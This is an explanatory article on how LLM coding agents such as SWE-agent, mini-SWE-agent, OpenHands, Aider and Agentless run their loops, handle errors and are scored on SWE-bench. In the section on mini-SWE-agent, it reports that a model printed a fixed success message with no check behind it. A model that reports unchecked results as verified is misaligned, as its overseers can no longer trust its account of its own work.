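# How LLM software-engineering agents work: SWE-agent, OpenHands, Aider and their successors

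## What is a software-engineering agent?

A software-engineering agent is a large language model that works on a software project through a surrounding program. The model outputs a request to read a file or run a command, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits a change or the program stops it. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and Matricon (2026) distinguish agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex from these assistants by their autonomy, since an agent can produce a complete proposed change from a description of the task. They say agents became an everyday category of tool in the first half of 2025. The research systems behind the idea are somewhat older.

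### One bug, and the words for it

Take a small library (a package of code that other programs reuse) for handling dates. A user asks it for 29 February 2000 and gets an error, although that day existed. Years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years, except in turn for centuries divisible by 400. Whoever wrote the library forgot the last clause:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
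```

The library's files live in a *repository*, a folder that comes with a record of every past change to it. The user reports the problem in an *issue*, a written bug report or request that sits alongside the repository on a hosting site such as GitHub. What the project needs in return is a *patch*, a set of changes to files, which programmers usually write as lines to remove and lines to add:

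```diff
-    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A developer who offers a patch to the project for review opens what GitHub calls a pull request.

The library also has a *test suite*, a collection of short programs that call its functions and compare the results with the correct answers. The suite might check that 2024 has a 29 February and 2023 does not. Evidently no test checks the year 2000, or the developers would have caught the bug, so the whole suite passes despite it. A careful fix therefore includes a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

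Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. The date library would easily fit in one, but most important projects would not. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected real issues from 12 popular Python projects and found that the code averaged 438,000 lines, excluding tests. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is more than four million tokens, while the largest context window among the models tested was about 100,000. Context windows have grown since then, but the developers' own fixes for those issues changed only about 33 lines on average, in one or two files, so much of the work is finding the few lines that matter.

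A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. Instead, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command", and ordinary software carries it out. The text that comes back is an *observation*. The *harness* is everything around the model: the instructions, the tools, the loop that passes requests and results back and forth, and whatever keeps track of the history. Many papers call it a scaffold, including *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which studies the source code of 13 open-source agents. An agent is the model and the harness together, so a different model in the same harness makes a different agent. This is easy to overlook when comparing products by name.

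### Three ways to get the fix

In *static prompting*, the simplest method, the model gets one prepared prompt and gives one answer, without acting or seeing any results. For example, a programmer pastes the issue and the `is_leap` function into a chat window and copies out the corrected line. This may well be enough for this bug, since the leap-year rule is common knowledge, but the programmer had to find the function first. If another file in the library reads dates from text using its own copy of the faulty rule, the model won't have seen it. The text "2000-02-29" will then still produce an error even though `is_leap` is correct, and nobody will find out until someone runs the code.

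Software can do the pasting, as it did in the first tests of SWE-bench by Jimenez and colleagues. A keyword search picked out files that shared words with the issue. The prompt contained instructions, the issue, those files and an example of a patch, and the model replied with a patch. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file the developers had changed in almost half of the tasks, and the model had no way to retrieve them.

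A fixed script splits the work into several prompts, in an order a programmer chose beforehand. For the date bug, the script might first give the model a list of files and have it pick the ones that look relevant, then show it those files and request several candidate patches, and finally select the best patch. The usual example is Agentless, which finds the code, repairs it and then ranks the repairs. Such a script would catch the second copy of the rule if the right file was selected early on, but it has no stage for going back to a missed file, even if later prompts reveal that the file is needed.

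The model works in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the previous one. It might begin by calling the library with 29 February 2000 to reproduce the error. It searches for the leap-year function, edits it and tries again, and the date works. It then tries the same date as text, gets an error, follows the error message to the other file and finds the duplicate rule there. It corrects that too, adds a test, runs the test suite and submits the patch. Nobody planned the detour through the second file; the model went there because the error message was in its context when it chose the next tool call.

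*Execution feedback* means observations that come from running code or tests, as opposed to reading files. A *step* is one call to the model plus the execution of whatever it asks for, and a *run* is the whole attempt, from first prompt to submission. The loop does not guarantee a complete patch. A model might stop after the first success and never try the text form. It would then produce the same incomplete patch as in the chat window, and the extra steps would make it cost more.

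### ReAct: where the loop comes from

The pattern of thought, action and observation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google that had nothing to do with programming. At the time, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *ReAct* called this a "static black box" because the model relies only on its own memory and cannot look anything up. Other systems had models choose actions in games or on websites, but mostly gave them no room to reason about those actions. ReAct combined reasoning and acting, which is where its name comes from.

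At time *t* an agent has a context *cₜ* = (*o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*), the sequence of observations and actions so far. It picks its next action from a set *A* according to a policy π(*aₜ* | *cₜ*), which gives the probability of each action given the context. ReAct enlarges *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language, and calls an element of *L* a thought. A thought joins the context, where it can influence later choices, but it changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. In the date example, "the constructor works now, so the fault must be in the code that reads text" would be a thought, opening the file would be an action, and the contents of the file would be the observation.

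Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B model a few hand-written examples of this format and tested it on question answering, fact-checking, a text game about household chores and a simulated web shop. For question answering and fact-checking, which both used Wikipedia, the model could only search for an article, find a string in it, or finish with an answer. It did better on both tasks when it interleaved thoughts with actions than when it acted without thoughts. ReAct did better than chain-of-thought on fact-checking but slightly worse on question answering.

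They hand-labelled 50 wrong answers to those questions from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under chain-of-thought and none under ReAct. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. ReAct's reasoning errors included cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

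Why ReAct worked is also disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on tasks such as the household game, the gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the problem, rather than from the interleaving or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted the results. If that is right, the original experiments are poor evidence for the value of written thoughts. They still largely support letting a model act and observe the results, because the version without thoughts could do that too. Coding agents depend most on this ability to act and observe. Of the 13 agents that Rombaut examined, seven use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure.

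### SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider

Researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent to take a GitHub issue and try to fix it without human help. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) treats the language model as a new kind of computer user with its own needs, and gives it purpose-built commands for moving around a repository and editing files. The project descends directly from ReAct and SWE-bench, and Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan worked on all three.

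Researchers at Princeton and Stanford now maintain SWE-agent, but according to its project page, most of their effort goes into a successor, mini-SWE-agent. A later version of the page's notice, reproduced in unsubbed's *SWE-agent*, recommends the successor. LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* describes it as about 100 lines of Python with no special tools, only bash, the standard command line on Linux. The maintainers say it performs as well as the original, which became known for its purpose-built commands.

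OpenHands, originally called OpenDevin, was first inspired by Devin, a commercial "AI software engineer" from Cognition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHands*, describe it as a platform on which anyone can build agents that write code, use a command line and browse the web. By then, more than 188 people from universities and companies had contributed to the platform, and its licence allows commercial use.

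OpenHands is still actively developed, now mainly as Agent Canvas, a workspace for running several agents side by side. Vinson's *OpenHands in August* counts eight releases of Canvas in August 2026. Users can connect agents from other makers, including Claude Code and Codex, according to the OpenHands documentation. Brethof AI's *OpenHands Agent Canvas review* reports that Canvas is still in beta and that the separate command-line version of OpenHands is no longer actively maintained. In research papers, "OpenHands" usually means a particular harness around a model, but a developer today may use the name for a workspace running another maker's agent.

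Aider is the oldest of the three. According to noze's *Aider*, Paul Gauthier released it in May 2023 as a tool for pair programming in the terminal. A developer asks for a change in a chat and watches the edits appear. Aider (2024) explained, under the heading "Interactive, not agentic", that the tool's autonomy was limited on purpose to avoid long delays, high costs and repeated review of wrong solutions. Rombaut counts no tools that the model can call, because the user directs the work. Aider does offer to run the tests and pass failures back to the model for repair, so it has a small loop. It is best regarded as a borderline case that is useful for comparison.

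Development of Aider has slowed. Version 0.86.0 came out in August 2025, according to changelogs-info, and in November 2026 the newest release on the Python package index was still 0.86.2. Aider's description there, *AI Pair Programming in Your Terminal*, still recommends Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. Some users started a separate version, aider-ce, because the original had been "painfully slow in receiving updates". People still use the original, though. *Aider*, an entry in Amplifying's index of coding agents, estimates that 550 public commits (recorded changes to a repository) carried Aider's signature in the week to 25 October 2026.

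### The agents most developers use now

Working programmers are more likely to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than SWE-agent, OpenHands or Aider. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a JetBrains Research survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026. Claude Code led with 39%, up from 18% in January. GitHub Copilot had 21%, Cursor had 12%, and OpenAI's Codex, which developers can run in a terminal as Codex CLI, had risen from 3% to 16% in about half a year. OpenCode, an open-source agent without a large company behind it, reached 7%. JetBrains sells coding tools itself, but it weighted the sample to correct for familiarity with its products, and those products did not rank highly.

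Traces in public code also suggest that agents are widely used. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) looked for configuration files and signatures that agents leave behind. It found them in 72% of about 12,800 projects created since late August 2025, compared with 26% of older projects. The method misses agent use when developers remove the traces. But a great many of the new projects are themselves about AI agents, so the 72% figure probably overstates how common agents are in other kinds of software.

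Some popular agents are hard to study. Rombaut had to exclude Claude Code from his study because Anthropic publishes no source code for it, and Cursor for a similar reason. Anyone can read the source code of SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider, change one part and measure the effect, so researchers can use them to investigate design questions that they couldn't investigate with a closed product.

Many of those measurements use SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real GitHub issues, each with a copy of the repository from before the developers fixed the problem. An agent gets the issue and the code and submits a patch. The evaluators then run tests that were hidden from the agent, such as one that uses the date 29 February 2000, along with others that check that nothing else has broken. A task is resolved if all of these tests pass, and the *resolve rate* is the share of tasks that an agent resolves.

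## What happens in the loop, step by step?

The loop takes very little code. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues wrote a first working agent in about 60 lines of Python. Their team's mini-SWE-agent follows the same plan with better error handling, and is short enough to read in one sitting. People also use it for real work. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested it as one of three production harnesses, alongside Claude Code and OpenCode.

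### The algorithm

The pseudocode below condenses version 2 of mini-SWE-agent. It follows the source code in *MiniSWE-Agent Scaffold* (2026), an engineer's annotated copy from March 2026.

```
messages = [system_message, task_message(issue)]
repeat:
    if the step limit or cost limit is reached:
        stop without a patch
    reply = call_model(messages, tools=[bash])
    if reply has no valid bash call:
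        append an error message to messages
        go back to the top of the loop
    append reply to messages
    for each command in reply:
        output, code = run_in_new_shell(command, timeout)
        if code is 0 and output begins with the submission line:
            stop; the patch is the rest of output
        append code and shortened output to messages
```

The system message is a single sentence that describes the model as an assistant that can use a bash shell. The task message is much longer and contains the issue, rules about commands, directions for submitting and a recommended workflow: read the relevant files, reproduce the problem, edit the source, rerun the script and try edge cases.

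No code enforces that workflow. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, printed the complete message list of a real run in which the task was to test the Collatz conjecture, which holds that the number sequences generated by a simple rule always reach 1. The model listed the files, searched them for existing code, wrote and ran a script, and submitted. It skipped the edge cases, although that version's instructions also recommended testing them. An observation is only as informative as the command that produced it. The model's script printed that all starting numbers up to a million had reached 1, but the model had written that message into the script as a fixed string, with no check behind it. The conclusion was still sound, because a sequence that never reached 1 would have kept the script running forever.

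### The leap-year bug as a run

This invented example shows how a run on the leap-year bug might go. In this copy of the library, the leap-year rule is in only one file. In each block, a dollar sign marks a command and the lines after it are the output, shortened in places.

**Step 1: search.** The model's context contains the instructions and the issue, but no code yet. The model infers that some function must decide which years are leap years, so it searches the code for "leap".

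```
$ grep -rn "leap" --include="*.py" .
./datelib/rules.py:12:def is_leap(year):
./datelib/rules.py:18:        return 29 if is_leap(year) else 28
./tests/test_rules.py:4:def test_leap_day():
```

**Step 2: read.** The first two results are in the same file, so the model prints the lines from one to the other.

```
$ sed -n '12,18p' datelib/rules.py
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

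def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        return 29 if is_leap(year) else 28
```

**Step 3: reproduce.** The model writes that this rule rejects every century year, including 2000, and that it will confirm the failure before changing anything.

```
$ cat <<'EOF' > repro.py
from datelib import make_date
print(make_date(2000, 2, 29))
EOF
python repro.py
ValueError: February 2000 has 28 days
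```

**Step 4: edit.** The error matches the explanation. The model adds the missing clause to line 13 with `sed`, a standard command for replacing text.

```
$ sed -i '13s/year % 100 != 0/(year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)/' datelib/rules.py
```

This command prints nothing, so the observation is just a return code of 0, which usually means success. But `sed` also returns 0 when it finds nothing to replace, so the model has no evidence yet that the file has changed.

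**Step 5: rerun.** The model runs the script again and adds a check that the code still correctly treats 1900 as a non-leap year.

```
$ python repro.py && python -c "from datelib.rules import is_leap; print(is_leap(1900))"
2000-02-29
False
```

In step 6, the model runs the test suite, saves its change as a patch and prints the patch for inspection. It makes these three tool calls in one reply, since version 2 allows several at once.

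```
$ python -m pytest -q
31 passed in 0.24s
$ git diff -- datelib/rules.py > patch.txt
$ cat patch.txt
--- a/datelib/rules.py
+++ b/datelib/rules.py
-    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

No test covers the year 2000, so the 31 passing tests show only that the edit didn't break anything they check. A developer would now add a test for 2000, but mini-SWE-agent's instructions for SWE-bench forbid changes to test files.

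**Step 7: submit.** The model writes that the patch contains only the intended change, then prints the submission line followed by the patch.

```
$ echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT && cat patch.txt
```

The harness finds the submission line at the top of the output and ends the run, which took seven calls to the model and nine commands. Batching reduces the number of calls, but the model has to choose all the commands in a batch before it receives any of their results. In step 6, the model saved the patch before receiving the test results. That was harmless in this run because it could still edit the code instead of submitting.

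### What the model knows at each step

The model has no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the whole message list each time. That list is the model's only information about the run. At step 5 it has ten messages: the two opening ones, four replies and four observations. Each step adds two more, and this growth becomes a problem in long runs.

The definition of the shell tool goes to the model along with the list, also as text. *MiniSWE-Agent Scaffold* gives an example with the open model Qwen3-14B, in which adding the definition lengthened a prompt from under 40 tokens to 180.

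The list is a history of the run, so parts of it go out of date. After step 4, it still contains the faulty function from step 2 in full, and the corrected line first appears as code in the patch printed at step 6. Until then, the model has to infer the file's current contents from the old text and its own edit command. If a colleague changed the same file during the run, the list would show no sign of it until the model read the file again or a command failed.

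In version 2, each of the model's replies has a text field for its reasoning and a separate field for tool calls. In version 1, both were in the same text, with the command between triple backticks. The reasoning comes before the command and both stay in the list, so the reasoning can influence the commands that follow, as a thought does in ReAct. Many newer models also reason privately before the visible reply. Whether any of that private text is added to the list depends on the model's provider and the harness.

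The harness executes only the command, so nothing forces the command to match the reasoning. Rombaut cites a study of three agents by Bouzenia and Pradel, in which the command didn't match the reasoning in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. These mismatches were strongly correlated with failure, but they may not have caused it, since a confused model might produce both.

mini-SWE-agent starts a new shell for every command, so changes to files persist but the state of the shell does not. If the model moves into the `datelib` folder with `cd` in one command, the next command starts back in the original folder, and the model has to repeat the `cd` or write out full paths. Most earlier agents kept one shell open throughout the run, and mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* explains why its developers gave that up. With an open shell, the harness has to detect when a command has finished, and every method they tried was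 unreliable. A bad command could also kill the shell, and interrupting a command could garble the output of later ones. According to Lieret and colleagues, using a new shell each time causes few problems in practice and may even help, because the model has less hidden state to track.

### When a step goes wrong

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) assigns recovery from failures to the harness. mini-SWE-agent handles recovery mostly by adding the error to the message list and calling the model again. The model then has to determine how to respond to the error.

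**Malformed actions.** The harness rejects a reply if it contains no tool call, names a tool other than `bash`, omits the command or has arguments that the harness cannot parse. It then adds an error message with an example of a correct call. The message also refers the model back to the submission instructions, because a model that has finished may write a closing summary instead of submitting.

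Version 1 stored each reply before parsing it, as Gulati's diagram of the loop shows, so the model could compare its faulty reply with the error message. The March 2026 code parses first and never adds a rejected reply to the message list. The model therefore gets an error message about a reply it can no longer read, and it loses any reasoning in that reply.

**Commands that hang.** Suppose that at step 3 the model had written a script that starts on 1 January 2000 and moves forward one day at a time until it reaches 29 February. The faulty library never produces that date, so the script would run forever. The harness stops waiting after a set time and returns whatever output it has, along with a return code of −1 and a description of the error. Lieret and colleagues set the limit at 30 seconds in their tutorial. Their example is `vim`, a text editor that hangs because it waits for someone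 to type. They also prevent some hangs with settings that turn off progress bars and page-by-page display.

A time limit stops slow commands as well as stuck ones. If a project's test suite takes longer than the limit, the model gets a timeout error even if nothing is wrong with the code. It then has to run fewer tests at a time or start the suite in the background and read the results later.

In the SWE-bench configuration, the harness shortens any output over 10,000 characters. It keeps the first and last 5,000, with a note between them giving the number of characters removed. It also adds a warning that suggests a narrower search, printing only part of a file, or saving the output to a file and searching that. Keeping the end of the output is sensible because Python usually prints the actual error on the last line of an error report. But if a test fails halfway through a long log, the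 details may be in the missing part. The harness saves the full output in its own record of the run, which researchers can read later, but does not send it to the model.

**Cut-off replies.** Providers limit how much text a model can produce in one call, so a long reply may stop in the middle of a command. Liu and Han found signs that it matters how a harness handles such replies. On 445 SWE-bench tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The gap coincided with cut-off replies, which OpenCode does not continue. This was only one model of seven, and a model that seldom writes such long replies would hardly be affected.

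### How a run ends

mini-SWE-agent checks its step and cost limits before each call to the model. The harness only learns what a call cost once it is over, so the last call can take the total somewhat past the cost limit. The SWE-bench instructions and observations contain no running count of steps or money. A model one step from the cut-off therefore has no sign that it should submit what it has.

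A run can also end because time or space runs out. The harness executes commands in a container, an isolated copy of the project's environment, which has a fixed lifetime. Once it shuts down, no command can run. According to Liu and Han, mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, so a run stops when the message list outgrows the context window. If the harness hits an error it has no rule for, it records the details and an empty patch, and then the program crashes. Because the harness saves the message list after every step, researchers can see what happened before the crash.

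Most of these endings lose the model's work. The harness takes a patch only from a successful submission, so if the leap-year run had hit its limit after step 6, the harness would have returned nothing, even though the corrected file and the finished `patch.txt` were both in the container. Evaluators can reduce this loss by testing the files as the agent left them. Most runs that hit a limit still failed when Liu and Han scored them like any other run.

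The harness accepts a submission only if the submission line is the first line of the output and the command returns 0. It then takes everything below that line as the patch, without looking at the project's files. If `patch.txt` does not exist, the `cat` command fails and the run continues. If the model edits the code after saving the patch and does not save it again, the harness accepts the old version. The instructions therefore require the model to inspect the patch in a separate command before submitting it. They also require it to list only the source files the patch should change, which keeps out helper scripts such as `repro.py`.

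OpenJarvis, another open-source project, includes its own version of mini-SWE-agent in which a reply without a tool call ends the run. The model normally finishes there with a closing summary, which would be an error in mini-SWE-agent. The harness then creates the patch by comparing the files with the originals. This prevents the model from submitting an outdated patch, but any debugging lines it left in the source files are included. The model can also end the run by accident if it writes a plan without including a command. This version allows 120 seconds per command and 30 calls by default, so a run that needs 40 steps would fail under the default limit.

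### How programmers write the loop

mini-SWE-agent uses an ordinary `while` loop and handles special cases with exceptions, Python's mechanism for breaking off what a program is doing and jumping to code that deals with the problem. Version 1 had one family of exceptions that let the run continue and another that ended it. In version 2, a format error, a reached limit, a submission and an interruption by the user all work the same way. Each adds one or more messages to the list, and the loop stops only if the last message is marked as an exit. A user can therefore break in with a correction, which the model reads on its next call as part of the same history.

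OpenHands puts a single cycle in a function called `step()`, which a surrounding program calls repeatedly. According to the OpenHands documentation, each call first executes any pending actions before calling the model. This makes it easy to pause between the model's choice of a command and its execution, for example so that a user can approve the command. `step()` can also shorten the history before calling the model, so a run that would end in mini-SWE-agent because the history is too long may continue in OpenHands.

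Some programmers use recursion instead, where the function for one step calls itself to begin the next. The model receives the same input either way, although a very long run can exceed the programming language's limit on nested calls. A state graph can change the agent's behaviour more, because the programmer defines stages such as "search", "edit" and "test" and the permitted moves between them. If the graph has no path from "test" back to "search", the agent, like a fixed script, cannot go back for a file it missed.

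## Who decides the next step: the model, a script or the user?

In mini-SWE-agent, the model chooses every command and the harness carries it out. Other agents leave some of those choices to a person or a prewritten script. Rombaut compared these arrangements by reading the source code of 13 open-source agents, chosen from 22 candidates. He traced the main loop call by call in one saved version of each agent's code, and cited a file and line number for every claim. He worked alone, using language models to help him navigate the code. When he rechecked 296 of his claims, 267 held up, 19 needed correcting (mostly the line numbers) and 10 were minor simplifications. He did not run the agents on any tasks, so his comparison covers what each design allows, not how well it performs.

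| Main control structure | Who chooses the next step | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| User-driven loop | The user, apart from automatic repairs | Aider |
| Fixed pipeline | A script | Agentless |
| Phases | A script between phases, the model within them | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| ReAct loop | The model | SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode |
| Tree search | The model, with a search procedure that returns to earlier points | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |

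Rombaut identifies five basic loop types: ReAct, planning before acting, testing an edit and repairing it, making several attempts, and tree search. All but two of the 13 agents combine at least two of these types; the exceptions, Agentless and mini-SWE-agent, are deliberately simple. SWE-agent normally runs a ReAct loop, but it can also attempt a task several times and have a reviewer model pick the best patch. Because most agents mix loop types, a benchmark comparison between a "ReAct agent" and a "pipeline" usually involves several differences at once.

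### Aider: the user decides

The user controls Aider's outer loop by adding files to the chat and asking for a change. The model replies with edits as text, and Aider applies them. The model cannot search the repository or open a file. It gets a map of the code and can name a file it needs, but the user decides whether to add it.

Aider's inner loop runs without the user. After each edit, Aider runs a linter, a program that finds errors such as undefined names without executing the code. It can also run the project's tests. If either check fails, Aider sends the errors to the model to fix, up to the limit set by `max_reflections`.

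This arrangement makes it easy for users to apply what they already know. A user who remembers that the date library has two copies of the leap-year rule can add both files and get both corrected in one reply. But if the user adds only one, the model cannot search for the other, and the existing tests still pass, so the inner loop has no failure to repair.

A benchmark has no user, so a script took the user's place when Aider was run in 2024 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The script pasted in the issue and accepted every suggestion. It then checked whether the result was "plausible", meaning that the edits had applied cleanly and there were no lint errors or failing tests. If not, it started over, alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for up to six attempts. Aider resolved 79 tasks (26.3%), compared with 20.3% for the previous best entry on the leaderboard, though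 both figures are now outdated.

In the same run, 208 patches passed the script's checks on the first attempt, but only 61 of them were correct. On the other 147 tasks, the script stopped with a wrong patch without using its remaining attempts. A user reading those patches might have caught some of the mistakes.

### Agentless: a script decides

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether fixing issues required an agent at all. Their alternative is a script that calls the model at fixed points:

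1. **Files.** The model reads the issue and a list of the repository's files, and ranks the files most likely to need changes. A separate search looks for code whose meaning resembles the issue. The script combines the results and keeps three files.
2. **Functions and classes.** The model sees an outline of those files, mainly the names and parameters of their functions and classes, and picks the relevant ones.
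3. **Lines.** The model reads the full code of its selection and names the places to edit. The script takes four separate answers.
4. **Patches.** For each of the four answers, the model writes ten patches. It writes each one without seeing the others or any test results.
5. **Tests.** The model writes several tests that try to reproduce the bug. The script discards any that fail to show the bug on the original code, and keeps the most common of the rest.
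6. **Selection.** The script runs the project's existing tests on all 40 patches and keeps those with the fewest failures. Of these, it keeps the ones that pass the new test, if there are any. It then ignores differences in spacing and comments and submits the patch that occurs most often.

With GPT-4o, the vote alone resolved 77 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Filtering the patches with the existing tests before the vote raised this to 81, and adding the new tests raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct on 126 tasks, so the script failed to choose a correct patch on 30 of them. The new tests were unreliable. For 213 tasks, the model wrote a test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of these tests passed with the developers' own fix.

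A script like this is easy to inspect, repeat and interrupt. Agentless saves the results of each stage to disk, so a researcher can restart from any stage or process many tasks in parallel. The script is also convenient for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version of Agentless so that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could focus on writing patches.

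The script cannot return to an earlier stage, however. Xia and colleagues found that the locations the developers had edited were still under consideration in 82% of tasks after the first stage, 58% after the second and about half after the third. No later stage can recover a lost location, though sometimes the bug can be fixed somewhere else. *PatchPilot* (2025) similarly criticizes Agentless because, when every candidate fails validation, it cannot use the failures to improve its patches or reconsider the cause of the bug.

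### AutoCodeRover: a script with a loop inside

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) lets the model control the search but not the whole run. In the search phase, the model can request classes, methods or pieces of code by name, several at a time. After each round of results, the harness asks the model whether it has enough information. Once it does, the model names the likely locations of the bug. The harness passes these locations and the code collected so far to a separate patch phase, where the model writes a patch. If the patch has the wrong format or cannot be applied, the model can retry, with a limit of three attempts.

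In one issue for Django, a framework for building websites, a user asked for an error message to include the invalid value. AutoCodeRover's model looked up the class named in the issue, found two methods that the issue hadn't mentioned, read both, and changed one. Agentless can also narrow its search from a class to a method, but AutoCodeRover's model can keep looking up new names until the search phase ends.

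Separating the phases keeps runs short and gives the model few ways to go wrong. With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover used about 37,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 245,000 for SWE-agent, and resolved about the same share of tasks. But the model cannot try out an edit during the search or search again once it is writing the patch. It is also limited to the types of search that the programmers thought of. SWE-agent resolved 23 tasks that AutoCodeRover did not, mainly because AutoCodeRover's model kept requesting types of search that did not exist, such as looking up a file by name. Prometheus also works in phases, but its programmers let it return to earlier phases to retry.

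### Tree search: going back to an earlier step

In an ordinary ReAct loop, a model that makes a bad edit can undo it, but the edit and the reasoning behind it stay in the message list. Tree search lets the harness return to the point before the mistake and try something else, so the steps form a tree with a branch for each alternative.

DARS-Agent, described in *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025), first completes an ordinary run. It then returns to selected points, earliest first, and branches only where the model created, added to or edited a file, or submitted a patch. The model is given the record of the earlier attempt and proposes alternative actions, and another model call chooses among them. At the end, a reviewer model picks one of the finished patches.

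With GPT-4o, this raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite from 21.7% to 37.0%, while the cost per task rose from $0.80 to $7.92. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 32.7% to 47% and the cost from $1.61 to $12.24. The baseline in each comparison is a single run, so part of the gain may come from having more attempts.

Moatless Tools can use Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, have a model score each new state and explain the score in writing. The harness then continues from wherever this formula gives the highest value:

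*UCT*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*, *a*) + *C* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)) + *αe*^(−*β*(*d*−1)) − *γ*√*d*

*V*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*. *N*(*s*) counts visits to that state, and *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried *a* there, so the second term favours actions tried less often. *d* is the depth in the tree. The third term encourages exploration near the start, and the fourth discourages very long branches. The constants *C*, *α*, *β* and *γ* set the strength of each effect. The harness also passes scores back up the tree, so a bad outcome lowers the value of the choices that led to it.

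The written explanations also matter, because without them the model tended to repeat nearly the same action when it returned to an earlier point. In one example, the model stopped after its tests had passed. The scoring model gave a low score and listed cases the tests might have missed. When the harness returned to that point, the model wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the bug. Across five models, the average relative improvement over the same agent without search was 23%. With GPT-4o, the resolve rate rose from 25.7% to 31.0%. *SWE-Replay* (2026) objects that model-written scores are often overconfident and that this method depends on the tool design of harnesses like Moatless.

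To return to an earlier state, a harness has to restore the files as well as the message list. DARS-Agent resets its container and reruns every command from the start of the tree to the branch point, so going back to step 40 means running 40 commands again, including any slow test suites. Moatless Tools keeps file changes in memory, with a separate copy for each state, so going back takes almost no time, but these copies only cover files. Neither method can undo a sent email or a change to a live database, so tree search is only practical where the agent's actions stay inside an environment that the harness can restore.

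### Starting again or revising

When a patch fails, an agent can revise it using the error messages or make a fresh attempt. Agentless only makes fresh attempts. Of the nine agents in which the model chooses the steps, six only revise, including OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent.

Revising a fix makes use of new information. In the date library, the error message from the first fix led the model to the second file, which an independent attempt would have had to find without that help. A fresh attempt, however, does not carry over a wrong theory about the bug. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. AutoCodeRover resolved 19% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt, so if every task had the same 19% chance, three attempts would resolve about 47%. They actually resolved 26%, evidently because some tasks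 are much harder than others and repetition does little for those. The 26% also counts a task as resolved if any of the three patches was correct, so a real user would still have to work out which one.

Working longer on one attempt and making several attempts in parallel can complement each other. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), allowing more steps helped most when the limit was low, and after that most further gains came from parallel attempts. The model in *SWE-Master* (2026) kept improving as the limit rose from 25 steps to 150, and reached a resolve rate of 61.4%. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that parallel attempts consistently did better than sequential ones on short programming problems with no repository to explore, even when the model saw its error messages. This result may not carry over to large projects,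 where there is more to discover. SWE-agent's retry option combines both methods by having the model revise its work within each run and a reviewer choose among several complete runs.

### Sub-agents: handing over part of the work

A model in charge of a run can also delegate part of the task to a *sub-agent*, a second agent that has its own message list and reports back to the main agent. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents support this explicitly.

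Codex CLI leaves the decisions to the model, which has tools to start a sub-agent, message it, wait for it, resume it and close it. The harness limits how deeply sub-agents can be nested. In OpenCode, the model chooses which specialist agents to call, such as one for planning and one for exploring code. The harness sets their permissions. By default, the explorer has no editing tools but can still use the shell. OpenHands treats delegation as an ordinary action, and the harness records it in the same log as everything else, so a developer can replay it later.

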